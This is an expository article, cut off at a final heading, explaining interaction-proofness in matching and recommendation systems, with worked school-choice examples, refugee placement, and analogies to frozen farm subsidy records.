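# Interaction-proof matching and recommendation systems

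## Matching markets, recommendations and the records that link them

A matching or recommendation system is interaction-proof when no returning participant can gain by behaving worse now to get better treatment later. In the standard example, a city gives parents a tool that recommends schools, and the tool learns from how each school's past pupils got on. A school that neglects a certain kind of pupil this year will look like a poor choice for that kind of pupil next year, and fewer of them will apply. If those pupils are expensive to teach, the school may be glad to see them go elsewhere. Ionescu, Du and colleagues (2021) named the problem and the property in *Incentives in Two-sided Matching Markets with Prediction-enhanced Preference-formation*. A reworked version, *Strategic Behavior in Two-sided Matching Markets with Recommendation-enhanced Preference-formation*, appeared in 2023 at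 NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference.

The property is a cousin of an older one, strategy-proofness, which economists worked out for markets that match people without using prices.

### Matching without prices

A two-sided matching market has two groups whose members need partners from the other group, such as students and schools, junior doctors and hospitals, or refugees and towns. Each participant's preferences are a ranking of the possible partners from best to worst. A matching mechanism is a fixed rule that turns all the rankings into one assignment without giving any school more students than it has places.

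A matching usually can't give everyone their first choice. In *College Admissions and the Stability of Marriage* (1962, reprinted in the *American Mathematical Monthly* in 2013), Gale and Shapley give an example with two colleges, A and B, and two applicants. The first applicant prefers A and the second prefers B, but A prefers the second applicant and B prefers the first. No assignment pleases all four. Gale and Shapley leaned towards the students because they thought that colleges exist for students.

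*School Choice* (2003), by Abdulkadiroğlu and Sönmez, brought matching theory to school districts and treats schools as objects for students to consume. A school in the model has places and a priority order but no preferences. State or local law sets the priorities, which might put siblings of current pupils first, then children within walking distance, with a lottery to break ties. This assumption was reasonable for the problem the paper addressed, but it means that schools, the only participants that return every year, make no decisions in the model.

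In random serial dictatorship, officials put students in a random order, and each student in turn takes the free place she ranks highest. Universities commonly assign dormitory rooms this way.

The Boston mechanism assigns students to schools in rounds. In the first round, each school considers only the students who ranked it first and permanently gives them places in priority order. In the second round, any school with places left considers the remaining students who ranked it second, and so on down the lists.

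Deferred acceptance, which Gale and Shapley devised, also starts with first choices, but schools hold applicants instead of admitting them immediately. A rejected student applies to the next school on her list. That school compares her with everyone it is already holding, keeps those with the highest priority and rejects the rest. When there are no more rejections, schools admit the students they are holding.

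Abdulkadiroğlu and Sönmez use a small example, which they take from the economist Alvin Roth, with three students and three schools of one place each. Here it is with names instead of symbols:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines's preferences | Birch | Ash | Cedar |
| Jonas's preferences | Ash | Birch | Cedar |
| Karim's preferences | Ash | Birch | Cedar |
| Priority at Ash | Ines | Karim | Jonas |
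| Priority at Birch | Jonas | Ines | Karim |
| Priority at Cedar | Jonas | Ines | Karim |

Under the Boston mechanism with honest lists, Jonas and Karim both apply to Ash in the first round. Ash takes Karim because he has higher priority, and Ines gets Birch. In the second round Jonas applies to Birch, where he has top priority, but Ines's place there is already final. Jonas ends up at Cedar, his last choice.

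Deferred acceptance starts the same way, with Ash holding Karim and Birch holding Ines. But when Jonas applies to Birch, Birch drops Ines for him. Ines then applies to Ash, where she ranks above Karim, so Ash drops Karim. Karim applies to Birch, which keeps Jonas, so Karim goes to Cedar. Ines ends up at Ash, Jonas at Birch and Karim at Cedar. Serial dictatorship ignores the priorities. If the draw puts Ines first, Jonas second and Karim third, Ines gets Birch, Jonas gets Ash and Karim gets Cedar.

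### Strategy-proofness, and why Boston wanted it

A mechanism is strategy-proof if no participant can do better by submitting a false ranking. The Boston mechanism is not strategy-proof. If Jonas pretends that Birch is his first choice, he competes with Ines for it in round one, wins on priority, and gets his second choice instead of his third. Under deferred acceptance he has no reason to pretend, because trying for Ash first doesn't hurt his chances at Birch. Under serial dictatorship a student's list has no effect on when her turn comes, so a false list can only make her take something worse.

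Jonas's lie also changes what the others should do. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each participant, in which nobody can do better by changing only their own. The three honest lists are not an equilibrium under the Boston mechanism, since Jonas can move up one rank by changing only his own list. Once he does, Ines falls to Cedar, and her best reply is to list Ash first, where she beats Karim. That puts Ines at Ash, Jonas at Birch and Karim at Cedar, and nobody can do better by changing their list alone. This is an equilibrium, but not a very good one, because Ines and Jonas would both prefer to swap and could do so without affecting Karim.

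Some parents in Boston knew how to rank schools strategically. *Changing the Boston School Choice Mechanism* (Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and colleagues, 2006), which analysed the city's data at the school district's request, describes a parents' group that advised its members either to rank an undersubscribed school first or to back up a popular first choice with a safe second one. The Lyndon, an elementary school, had 50 places; 151 families ranked it first and only 45 ranked it second, roughly as one would expect if families knew that a second-place ranking there was worthless.

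Other families did not know this. Of the 15,135 students in the analysis, 2,910 listed overdemanded schools as both their first and second choices, which wastes the second choice, and 782 of those students ended up without a place. Sixty-three of the 782 would have got into a school on their list if they had deleted the second entry. This small number is a lower bound because it counts only one kind of mistake, chosen because it can be identified in the data whatever a family really wanted.

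In July 2005 the Boston School Committee voted to switch to deferred acceptance. The superintendent's main argument was that families could now list their true choices without risk. He added that a strategy-proof algorithm "levels the playing field" for parents who strategise badly or not at all. The district also wanted honest lists so that officials could learn which schools families actually want, which they could not do from the old lists. *The Boston Public School Match* (2005), by Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and colleagues, points out that about 80 per cent of students got their stated first choice under the old system, but the district had been advising parents in its own guide to "consider choosing less popular schools".

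Deferred acceptance is strategy-proof only for the side that makes the proposals, so when students propose, it protects them but not the schools. A matching is stable if no student and school would both prefer each other to what they got. Hosseini and Pathak's survey, *Strategic Aspects of Stable Matching Markets* (2024), restates Roth's result that every stable mechanism leaves somebody able to gain from a false report. This looked harmless in Boston because the central office set the priorities, so schools had nothing to report, and Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues saw no sign that individual schools were gaming the system.

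### Predictions that shape what people want

A strategy-proof mechanism makes it safe for a parent to write down what she wants, but it does not help her decide what she wants, which many parents find harder. Under the No Child Left Behind Act of 2001, US districts had to offer a transfer to pupils at schools that missed their targets two years running, but fewer than 6 per cent of eligible students took it up. Wilson, Leland and colleagues held focus groups to find out why (*The Law of Choice and the Decision Not to Decide*, 2008). Many parents did not know they had a choice. Others were afraid of choosing badly, could not make sense of the information or did not trust the school system. Parents used average test scores and the make-up of the student body as cues, and either can be a poor guide to what suits a particular child.

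*SmartChoice* (Wilson, Leland and colleagues, 2009) describes an online recommender for families in Charlotte-Mecklenburg, North Carolina, that suggests schools for an individual student based on the parents' preferences and the child's needs and abilities. The software used a regression on the records of about 74,000 pupils from 2004 to 2006 to estimate how much a child's maths and reading scores would grow at each school, taking into account factors such as earlier scores, parents' education and learning disabilities. The team fitted separate models for 18 combinations of pupil characteristics, so that estimates for a school that had taught few children of a given kind would have a suitably wide margin of error. The software then dropped schools that looked worse than the one the child would attend anyway, and ranked the rest.

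Fifty-four people took part in the January 2008 sessions, and 50 of them said they were satisfied or very satisfied. Of the first 20 who answered a follow-up call, 12 had chosen a new school. Wilson and colleagues call this result only suggestive, which is fair given the small sample.

SmartChoice ranked schools by how similar pupils had done there in the past. It had 54 users in a district where about 8,200 families had children in schools covered by the transfer rule, so schools had little reason to care about their rankings. They would have much more reason to care if every family in the district used such a tool.

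Refugee placement uses predictions to rank refugees for each location, typically by their chance of finding work there, as Ionescu, Du and colleagues explain in the 2023 supplement to *Strategic Behavior in Two-sided Matching Markets with Recommendation-enhanced Preference-formation*. Refugees correspond to the students and locations to the schools, but the predictions do not advise the refugees. Switzerland's State Secretariat for Migration was the first government agency to adopt this approach, with a tool called GeoMatch trained on the agency's own register data and linked employment histories. *AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial* (2026) reports a trial of an early version on 2,000 cases, with three years of employment outcomes for each. Such tools have also been piloted in the United States, Canada and the Netherlands.

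### Predict, match, interact

Earlier work on refugee assignment separated two stages, building the predictive model and producing the match. Ionescu and colleagues added a third, in which the matched pair interact and produce new data, so that the stages form a loop.

In the first stage, a model trains on the interaction history, the stored record of who matched with whom, when, and how it turned out. The model's predictions then shift people's preferences. In the paper's example, a student first expects to score 80 at either school A or school B. The model predicts 100 at A and 80 at B. If she gives her own opinion and the prediction equal weight, her estimate for A rises to 90, her estimate for B stays at 80, and she ranks A first.

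In the second stage, she submits that ranking and the mechanism assigns her a place. In the third, her school decides how to treat her. It can spend 5 on extra preparation, which raises her score to 100 and leaves the school with a payoff of 95, or it can spend nothing, and she scores 80. Either way, the score goes into the history. The schools are returning agents because they take part in every round. Each round brings new students, who are non-returning agents because the market matches each of them once.

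Strategy-proofness is a property of the middle stage alone. It takes the rankings as given and guarantees that reporting them honestly is safe. The student in the example reported honestly, and the guarantee held for her. But her ranking was based partly on school B's record, which B had made. If B would rather not have students like her, it got what it wanted without submitting any report.

All of this can happen without an algorithm, because a guidance counsellor also predicts from what happened to earlier students. Ionescu and colleagues note that their model applies equally to human advice, but they worry more about software because families may find it more accurate and easier to trust.

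Economists already knew that schools can influence students' preferences from outside the mechanism, and Hosseini and Pathak mention raising fees as one way. A fee rise deters applicants immediately, whereas neglecting a pupil harms the school now and benefits it only later, through the record. In the example, the immediate loss is 15, the difference between 95 and 80.

Whether the trade is worth making depends on how much weight the school gives to later years. Economists express this with a discount factor, β, a number from 0 to just under 1 that gives the weight of the next round relative to this one. At β = 0.8, a payoff of 20 is worth 16 today if it comes next year and 12.8 if it comes the year after. A school that expects neglect to bring it an extra 20 next year, and nothing after that, would therefore go ahead at β = 0.8, since 16 is more than 15. At β = 0.7 the 20 is worth only 14,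 so the school does better to prepare the pupil properly. An agent's continuation value is the total it expects from the next round onward, discounted in this way. Students who never return to the market have no continuation value, so the analysis concentrates on the schools.

Each school also has to consider what the other is doing. A recommendation is a ranking, so B falls only if its record is worse than A's, and how much neglect that takes depends on A's conduct. A pattern of conduct will therefore last only if neither school can do better by changing its own, which is the same test that applied to Jonas and Ines.

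## What "interaction-proof" means

Whether a school gains by neglecting a pupil depends on its costs, its patience and how the system reacts to a bad result. Ionescu and colleagues combine these in one formal model and use it to define interaction-proofness.

### The pieces of the model

Once the mechanism assigns student x to a school, the school chooses from a set of possible outcomes O(x). For the school that can either prepare a student or not, the set is {80, 100}. Ionescu and colleagues assume that a student who will never return always wants the best outcome available, so the school alone chooses.

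Each outcome o has a value v and a cost c, and the school's utility is u = v − c, which is 95 if it prepares the student and 80 if it doesn't. The student has no costs, and each outcome has the same value for her as for the school, so the school cares about her score as much as she does. If the school got only half the credit for her extra 20 points, it would stop preparing her once the cost passed 10.

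The outcome goes into the history, H, but what it cost the school and why the school chose it do not.

The system then fits a predictor h to the history by searching a family of functions for the one with the smallest error on past outcomes, as measured by a loss function the designer picked. Given any student and school, h predicts an outcome. The simulation in Ionescu and colleagues' 2021 preprint uses a very simple predictor, which averages the results of the past students at each school whose entry levels were closest to the new student's. By default, it uses only the closest student, so one neglected student can determine the forecast for the next student like her.

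Finally, an integration function combines the forecast with what the student already thought. It can take any form, but a weighted average is the easiest to follow. If w is her own estimate for a school and λ is the weight she gives to the forecast, her new estimate is

(1 − λ) · w + λ · h

The student who gave her own estimate and the prediction equal weight had λ = ½. At λ = 0 she would ignore the prediction, but her own estimate may still depend on how the school has behaved. In the 2021 simulation, that estimate is the school's average result from the year before. In refugee placement, the function returns the prediction unchanged, so the locations' own estimates play no part.

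The same setup applies to other markets. On a job site that learns from past moves, employers are the returning agents, and the outcome might be whether a new recruit passes probation. Ionescu and colleagues suggest that an employer could have a reason to interact strategically if assessing candidates is expensive or the law limits its choice of applicants.

### The school's decision problem

Let U(x) be the most that a school can expect in total, from this round onward, when it has student x. Then

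U(x) = max over o in O(x) of { u(o) + β · E[ U(x′) | o ] }

For each outcome o, the school adds this round's utility to the discounted value of entering the next round with o on its record, then picks the outcome with the larger total. The school uses an expectation, E, because it doesn't yet know next year's student, x′. U appears on both sides because we calculate next year's value assuming the school will choose well then too. U also depends on everything already in the history, which this notation leaves out.

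Next year's match depends on how the other schools behave and what they want, who arrives and what they already think, how the predictor reacts to the new entry, and how far students follow the predictor. The expectation averages over all of these.

With only two outcomes, the school gains from neglect only if the bad score raises its continuation value by more than the 15 it gives up today. Suppose one bad score improved the school's intake by g points in every later year. Those gains would be worth βg/(1 − β) today, which is 4g at β = 0.8, so the school would gain from neglect if g were above 3.75.

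At β = 0.8, a gain of 100 that arrives in ten years is worth only 10.7 today, so a school would not give up 15 today for it. *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (Cen, Ilyas and Mądry, 2023) does not discount future payoffs. Users in its model care about the payoff they get once the platform's view of them stops changing, however long that takes. Cen and colleagues think this is closer to how people reason, because users think about how a platform uses their data without much regard for when. Without discounting, the ten-year wait would not deter anyone, so the same system could pass one version of the test and fail the other.

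### The definition

A returning agent interacts truthfully if in every round it picks the outcome with the highest utility for that round alone. The word "truthful" marks the parallel with honest rankings, although the school makes no statement that could be true or false. An agent interacts strategically if it picks a worse outcome for itself now to change how the system treats it later. A system is interaction-proof if no returning agent can gain by interacting strategically. In the equation, this means that the outcome with the highest u must always have the highest total.

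In an interaction-proof system, a participant's behavior today can still affect the future, as long as the participant never gains more from that effect than they give up to produce it. Whether a system is interaction-proof therefore depends on its participants as well as its software. The same recommender can be interaction-proof for impatient schools but not for patient ones, which put more weight on future gains. Strategy-proofness is more robust because it holds whatever the participants want.

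An interaction-proof system can still be bad for its users. Cen and colleagues imagine a platform that gives the user a payoff of −1 whatever she does. She can't gain by behaving strategically, but she has no reason to use the platform. Their definition of a trustworthy platform therefore also requires a minimum payoff.

### What the definition leaves open

**Other participants' conduct.** "No agent can gain" might mean that truthful interaction is best for a school whatever the other schools do, or only that it is best when they are truthful too. Suppose a school that neglects pupils loses 15 now and gains 12 next year, as long as its neighbour treats every pupil properly. At β = 0.8, the 12 is worth 9.6 now, which is less than the 15 lost, so neither school starts. But if the neighbour starts driving costly pupils away, more of them will turn up at the first school, which might then gain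 25 from neglect. That is worth 20 now, which is more than the 15 lost. Truthful conduct by both schools is therefore a Nash equilibrium, but it is not each school's best reply to everything the other might do.

Strategy-proofness is the stronger kind of guarantee. Kolumbus and Nisan (2021), in *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, chose the weaker kind for a related property. They call a game between users of learning software "manipulation-free" if it is a Nash equilibrium for all users to give their software true information. Ionescu and colleagues don't say which kind they mean, but they test whether one school gains by deviating while the other stays truthful, and whether a pattern of conduct is a Nash equilibrium, which suggests the weaker kind.

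The stronger reading is also hard to satisfy in a market that repeats, because one school could base its conduct on another's past conduct. For example, it might agree to take costly pupils only as long as its neighbour does. Ionescu and colleagues exclude such strategies from their proofs and assume that a school treats unwanted pupils the same way every year. They argue that schools would not openly discuss a discriminatory policy and could hardly prove that another school was following one. This is a good argument against open threats but a weaker one against quiet imitation, since a school that sees more costly pupils arriving can cut its own effort without proving anything.

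**Beliefs.** The expectation in the equation is based on someone's beliefs. Ionescu and colleagues take it over a "(believed) distribution" of next year's matches and do not discuss what follows if the belief is wrong. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) hold that whether a user is strategic depends only on how she believes the platform chooses content, not on how it actually does. They describe someone who would enjoy a cat video but expects that showing interest will bring her nothing but cat videos. She may stop the video early if she thinks the app tracks viewing time, or watch it without pressing the like button if she thinks the app tracks only likes.

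It seems best to define interaction-proofness by how the system works, not by what users believe about it, since otherwise a false rumour could make a system lose the property. But then the property won't be enough to make users behave truthfully. Users who wrongly believe they can steer the system will keep trying, just as a parent who still believes the old tricks work may submit a false list under deferred acceptance.

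**Ties.** If preparing the pupil cost 20, the school would get 80 either way, and even a slight hope of a better intake would be enough for it to decide against her. She would lose 20 points, but the school would have given up nothing, so on a literal reading it would have interacted truthfully. In their 2023 model, Cen and colleagues assume that a truthful user, whom they call "naive", chooses at random among equally good options. A school that always settled the tie against the pupil would not count as truthful under that assumption.

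### How it differs from other kinds of manipulation

Jonas gained in the same round by falsely ranking Birch first, whereas a school that neglects a pupil gains later, without reporting anything to the mechanism. A system can have either weakness without the other. Random serial dictatorship is strategy-proof, but Ionescu and colleagues prove that a system built around it can reward neglect. If a district used the Boston mechanism and kept no records, parents would have a reason to lie, but schools would not have a reason to neglect pupils.

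Attacks on recommender systems usually involve fake users or ratings, as when a restaurant owner posts fifty reviews under invented names. Schools usually can't invent pupils, because public records show who went where. They can only change what happens to real ones. The resulting entry in the history is accurate, since the neglected pupil did score 80, so a filter that looks for fake data would find nothing wrong.

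The restaurant owner wants to move up the rankings, whereas the school may want to move down some pupils' rankings. Even the lower ranks matter because places are limited. If a pupil's first choice is full, she goes to her second, so a school that doesn't want her can gain by dropping from second to third on her list.

Strategic classification studies people who change their own features before an algorithm evaluates them. Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, mention students who retake the SAT or choose easier classes to get into college, and borrowers who open or close credit cards to raise their credit scores. Each applicant in their model acts before the decision and faces it once, whereas a school acts after the match and returns to be matched again. The two problems look much alike if one treats a school's record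 as features that the recommender evaluates the next year, except that the school changes its features through what it does to someone else.

Results in this literature can also depend heavily on how applicants break ties. Researchers usually assume that an applicant who cannot win by changing her features will leave them alone. Shao and colleagues show that if such applicants may change them anyway, the worst-case number of wrong decisions can grow by a factor of k, where k is the largest number of different profiles that can be made to look like the same one.

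People can also misinform software that acts for them. In one of Kolumbus and Nisan's examples, two firms each let a learning program decide how much to produce. The market price is 1 minus total output, and each unit costs either firm ½. If both firms enter their true costs, each program learns to produce 1/6, and each firm earns 1/36. If one firm enters a cost of 3/8 instead, its program produces more, the rival's program learns to produce less, and the firm's true profit rises to 1/32. If each firm enters the cost that is most profitable given the other's entry, both enter 2/5 and earn only 1/50 each. Much like the neglectful school, the firm accepts a loss, in this case from overproducing, to change what another learner does. But the firm gives false information to its own program, while the school gives no false information and the learner belongs to the platform.

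Participants may also make sacrifices because they are still finding out what they like. *Competing Bandits in Matching Markets* (Liu, Mania and Jordan, 2019) models participants, such as employers on an online labour platform, who learn which workers suit them by trying them out. In each round, every employer submits a ranking and the platform runs deferred acceptance. An employer scores each worker by the average result so far plus a bonus, which is larger for workers she has seldom tried. She may therefore rank a newcomer above someone with better results, even though she expects a slightly worse result in that round.

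This is honest, because she wants to improve her own knowledge and not to change what the platform infers about her. The recursive equation does not distinguish the two cases, since in both a worse choice today leads to a gain later. The definition therefore has to specify that the gain comes from the system's response. Liu and colleagues also checked whether an employer in their market can gain by submitting other rankings. If everyone else ranks workers in this way and only one stable matching exists, her total gain grows at most logarithmically with the number of rounds, so her average gain per round shrinks towards zero. They leave open what happens when there are several stable matchings.

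*Two-Sided Time-Independent Regret for Matching Markets with Limited Interviews* (Mirfakhar, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case nearer the boundary. A firm realises it has been hiring the worse of two applicants, but the better one has gone to another firm and doesn't know that anything has changed. The firm leaves its post empty for one round. Everyone can see the vacancy, so the applicant it turned away moves to the other firm, which prefers her, and the better applicant comes back. The firm gave up a round's work to change its later match, but it did so by declining a match rather than treating one badly, and the vacancy correctly showed that it wanted someone else.

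### Two hard cases

Suppose the preparation costs 25. The school gets 75 if it prepares the pupil and 80 if it doesn't, so it leaves her at 80 to save the cost. This is truthful interaction, even if costly pupils stay away next year as a result and the head teacher is delighted. The classification depends only on which choice gives the school the higher payoff today, not on how the school feels about the consequences or how the pupil fares.

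A scheming school whose preparation costs only 5 would leave the same entry in the history as the thrifty school. An inspector would need to know the cost to tell the two apart, but Ionescu and colleagues note that the outcomes a school could have chosen are generally private information. Making the system interaction-proof would change the scheming school's behaviour but not the thrifty one's.

A listener who "likes" a song only to teach a music app her taste is harder to classify. Cen and colleagues point out in the 2024 paper that she may enjoy 50 seconds of a song just as much whether she then clicks "like" or "dislike". If clicking takes no effort, she gives up nothing by doing it, so she is not interacting strategically. If it takes even slight effort, her best choice for today is not to click, and the same "like" becomes strategic.

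Another test is whether she would behave differently if she thought the app would ignore what she did. Cen and colleagues use a version of this test to detect strategic users. In their model, a strategic user's behavior may depend on what she believes about the algorithm and how many rounds remain, while a naive user's does not. By this test, the teaching "like" is strategic however little she loses by it, and the thrifty school is still truthful. But then no app with a working "like" button would be interaction-proof, even though the button is meant to let people steer the app.

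Keeping the sacrifice in the definition and asking how large it is is more useful. A listener who presses "like" on a song to get more of the same gives up nothing, and her "like" is closer to an honest report than to an attack. But if she skips a guilty-pleasure song she would have enjoyed because she is afraid of getting too many like it, she gives up some pleasure now, and the app gets false information about her taste.

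*Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) analyses "activist" users who distort their ratings to change what other users see, for those users' sake. Like a neglectful school, activists influence the system through the interaction history, but they fit the definition only to the extent that they gain from the change themselves. In the paper's model, the distortion leaves no user worse off.

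## Systems in which today's conduct cannot change tomorrow's match

A school that neglects a pupil gets 80 instead of 95, and it can make up the missing 15 only in later years. If nothing it does now can affect those years, it never catches up, so it does better to prepare the pupil. Ionescu and colleagues rely on this fact for their two examples of interaction-proof systems, both of which need stronger assumptions than they seem to.

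### A future that the school cannot move

In the recursive equation, a school that chooses outcome o gets u(o) now and expects β · E[ U(x′) | o ] later. Suppose the expectation comes to the same number, K, for every outcome the school could choose. Then

U(x) = max over o in O(x) of { u(o) + βK } = βK + max over o in O(x) of u(o)

Adding the same amount to every option leaves their order unchanged, so the outcome with the highest total is also the one with the highest u, and the school interacts truthfully. If β is 0.8, the school compares 415 with 400 when K is 400, and 3,295 with 3,280 when K is 4,000, a difference of 15 in both cases.

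K can vary from year to year, for example because a new housing estate brings more costly pupils or a neighbouring school closes. The proof requires only that the school's own choice has no effect on K. It holds for any β and any costs, so it covers both patient and impatient schools. If no school's conduct can affect anyone's match, truthful conduct is best whatever the other schools do, which is as strong a guarantee as strategy-proofness.

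The same proof appears in *Optimizing Patient Transitions to Skilled Nursing Facilities* (2022), which models a planner who sends hospital patients to nursing facilities. Each placement can affect which beds are free later. If placements have no such effect, the planner does best by minimising the cost of each one as it comes. Otherwise this short-sighted rule can go wrong, though perhaps not often. In an example with two kinds of patient and two facilities, it differs from the best rule in only one of eight situations, when a patient of one kind arrives and both facilities have a free bed. The short-sighted rule then fills the bed at facility 1, which the best rule keeps free by using facility 2.

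### Two systems that meet the condition

In one of Ionescu and colleagues' examples, students form their preferences only from attributes of the schools, such as distance, subjects taught and final examinations. Neglecting this year's pupil doesn't change how close a school is to next year's pupil's home, so the school gains nothing by it.

The other system uses only the interaction history that predates the algorithm. A family could still learn from it that a certain school used to do well with dyslexic children, which a list of attributes would not show. The system never adds results from later years, so a school can't change the system's forecasts about it.

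In their 2021 preprint, Ionescu and colleagues allow history from before the decision to introduce the algorithm. In the 2023 version of the paper, they move the cut-off to the announcement of that decision. If news leaks out, neither date is quite right, because the cut-off should be when schools first suspect that their results will count.

### Attributes that record conduct

A school's distance from a family's home is fixed, but much of what parents look up about a school is how its past pupils did, and the school's conduct affects that. *Do Parents Value School Effectiveness?* (Abdulkadiroglu, Pathak and colleagues, 2017) describes the directory that New York City gave to families choosing a high school. Each school's page listed its mission, programmes and courses, along with its graduation rate and its pass rates on the state's Regents exams. Harris and Larsen (2019) report that four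 earlier studies all found that parents prefer schools with high test scores as well as schools near home.

If a school with 20 pupils neglects one, who then scores 80 instead of 100, the school's average falls by one point. A recommender that treated the average as an attribute of the school would therefore respond to the neglect, even if it never used individual pupils' records. But a lower average puts off easy pupils as well as costly ones, so a school that wants to lose only its costly pupils would gain more from a forecast tailored to each kind of pupil.

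It also depends on how parents interpret the figures. Abdulkadiroglu and colleagues studied the choices of more than 250,000 New York applicants and found that demand followed the kind of pupils a school enrolled and, once they allowed for that, had no relation to how much the school improved its pupils' results. On this evidence, neglecting a few pupils would hardly change who applies. But the city's reports at the time did not include growth in test scores, so parents could not easily tell a school that taught well from one that enrolled strong pupils.

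Parents seem to respond to the quality of teaching when they have information about it. In *Social Interactions, Information, and Preferences for Schools*, Campos (2026) ran an experiment in Los Angeles with the parents of about 20,000 eighth-graders, who were choosing among nearby high schools. He randomly varied how many parents at each middle school received information, and whether it concerned the quality of the high schools, the quality of their pupils, or both. Parents who received information shifted towards schools that raised results more.

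Other parents at the same middle schools did so too, by about as much. Both effects appeared only where a large share of parents had received the information, which suggests that parents needed to discuss it before they acted on it. A school's record can therefore spread by word of mouth even if the recommender has no access to it. But Campos supplied the figures that parents discussed, so the experiment does not show that gossip alone would spread a school's record. Before the experiment, parents tended to underestimate the quality of the schools and overestimate the quality of the pupils.

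Even a weak reputation can break the condition, because it can change a student's own estimate of how well she would do at a school. Suppose a frozen recommender predicts a score of 90 for her at each of two schools, and she averages this forecast with her own estimate. If she has heard that pupils like her score 100 at both schools, she expects 95 at each. But if she has heard that one school let such a pupil down, and her own estimate there is 80 instead, the average for that school falls to 85 and she ranks it second. The condition therefore has to cover everything that shapes preferences, including what parents tell each other.

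A school may also change its attributes deliberately, for example by dropping a course that attracts pupils who are expensive to teach. This does not count as strategic interaction, since the school has not treated any pupil worse to influence the record. A system based on attributes could be interaction-proof and still let schools deter pupils in this way.

### Freezes that people foresee or doubt

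A freeze that schools expect can encourage more neglect than no freeze. Suppose the recommender normally looks back one year, and a bad result improves next year's intake by g. At β = 0.8, that improvement is worth 0.8g today, so a school gains from neglect only if g is above 18.75. If the district announces that it will freeze the record at the end of this year, a bad result this year will count in every later year. That is worth 4g, as in the earlier calculation, so a school gains from neglect once g is above 3.75.

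A freeze also fails if people expect it to end. US farm policy has long had this problem. The government pays some subsidies on "base acres", a record of what a farm planted in the past, so that farmers have no reason to plant a crop just for the subsidy. This is not a matching system, but farmers return every year and have a frozen record. According to the Congressional Research Service (2005), base acres had been frozen since the mid-1990s when a 2002 law gave farmers a "one-time" chance to update them. The update benefited 78 per cent of farms.

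Coble, Miller and Hudson (2008) found that farmers, on average, put the chance of another update in the next farm bill at about 40 per cent. If schools saw the same chance of a frozen recommender being reopened, and the reopened record would then count permanently, the expected gain from neglect would be 40 per cent of 4g, or 1.6g. Neglect would be worthwhile if g were above about 9.4, so a freeze that people don't trust can also be worse than a one-year memory.

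Fewer than 17 per cent of the farmers said they had adjusted their acreage or yields. The incentive may have been small. In the model in *Decoupled Farm Payments and the Role of Base Acreage and Yield Updating* (Bhaskar and Beghin, 2010), a farmer's optimal acreage is only 6.25 per cent higher when an update is certain than when there is no chance of one.

The farmers who expected more updates were eventually right. Turner (2026) notes in *Estimated Additional Base Acres Under OBBBA for Crop Year 2026* that a 2014 law let farms reallocate their base acres and that a 2025 law allows the first net increase since 2002, which he estimates at 30 million acres. In a policy brief, RaFF (2026) calls this increase "one-time" too.

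One reason for the latest change was that new entrants had no record. AgCountry, a farm lender, explains that the extra base acres were meant to address the concerns of young and beginning farmers who had none. A frozen school recommender would have the same problem with a school that opened after the freeze. If it used the new school's first few years of results, that school alone would have a reason to neglect costly pupils. If it used a default, that would last for ever. In their two-school model, Ionescu and colleagues assume the best possible outcome wherever a school has no history with a type of student. This is harmless when real results soon replace the assumption, but under a freeze it would permanently favour the new school. As more schools open, the case for updating the record grows stronger, and people have less reason to believe the freeze will last.

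### How much the future may move

When a system does respond to conduct, finding out how much response is too much does not require checking every plan a school could follow, such as neglecting pupils for three years and then reforming. The one-shot deviation principle, which Ray credits to David Blackwell in *More on The One-Shot Deviation Principle*, states that a plan is the best available in every situation exactly when nobody can gain by departing from it once and then returning to it.

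LSE's *Summary of Lecture 2*, from the same course, gives an informal proof. Suppose some other plan beats truthful conduct by 10. Because of discounting, everything after some distant date is worth less than 5 today, so the school could return to truthful conduct at that date and still be ahead. The plan then has a finite number of departures from truthful conduct. The school is truthful for good after the last one, so if undoing that departure would wipe out the gain, it benefits the school by itself. If not, we undo it and check the one before. The search must end at a single departure that benefits the school.

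The argument assumes that users discount future payoffs. In the notes' counterexample, a player repeatedly chooses a or b, forever, and gets a payoff of 1 if she chooses a infinitely often and 0 otherwise. If she plans to choose b every time, no single switch to a will help her, although choosing a every time would. The principle therefore may not hold for users who care only about their long-run outcome, like those in Cen and colleagues' 2023 model.

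Let o* be the truthful outcome, and let V(o) be what the school expects from the next round onward if it chooses o now and interacts truthfully ever after. Holding the other schools' conduct fixed, truthful interaction is optimal exactly when, in every situation and for every other outcome o,

u(o*) − u(o) ≥ β · [ V(o) − V(o*) ]

The left side is what the school loses this round by departing from truthful conduct, and the right side is what it gains later. "Every situation" means every kind of pupil and every possible record, including records that only an earlier departure could have produced. If the school can't affect the future, the right side is zero and the inequality always holds, because o* is by definition the best outcome for the current round.

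A system can learn from history and still pass. Suppose a school takes one pupil a year. An easy pupil is worth 100 to the school and requires no decision. A hard pupil is worth 95 if the school prepares her and 80 if it doesn't. The recommender uses only the most recent hard pupil's result. If she did well, next year's pupil will be hard with probability ½, and if she did badly, with probability ¼. The discount factor β is 0.8.

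Let D be the advantage, from next year onward, of having a bad record instead of a good one. Next year, the bad record lowers the chance of a costly pupil by ¼. An easy pupil is worth 5 more than a costly one, so this is worth 1.25. The bad record lasts into the following year only if an easy pupil comes, which has probability ¾, because a truthful school would prepare a costly pupil and so repair its record. Therefore

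D = 1.25 + 0.8 × ¾ × D

which gives D = 3.125. That is worth 2.5 today, much less than the 15 the school would give up. The comparison is the same whichever record the school starts with, so it never gains from neglect.

Now suppose that each costly pupil also needs support staff, who cost the school 30 whether or not it prepares her for the exam. She is worth 65 with preparation and 50 without, so the school still loses 15 by neglecting her. But an easy pupil is now worth 35 more than a costly one, which raises D to 21.875 and makes the gain from neglect worth 17.5 today. That gain exceeds the loss of 15, so the same software is no longer interaction-proof.

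Sobel (1981), in *Myopic Solutions of Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games*, gives conditions under which a long decision problem reduces to a single-period one. Each period's payoff must be the sum of a part due to the situation and a part due to the action, the next situation must depend on the action alone, and the player must be able to keep repeating the single-period solution. *A Note on “Myopic Solutions of Markovian Decision Processes and Stochastic Games”* shows by example that these conditions need strengthening. They would not be enough for interaction-proofness anyway. The single-period problem can include the effect of today's action on tomorrow's situation, so a school could solve it correctly and still choose neglect.

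### Five routes to the property

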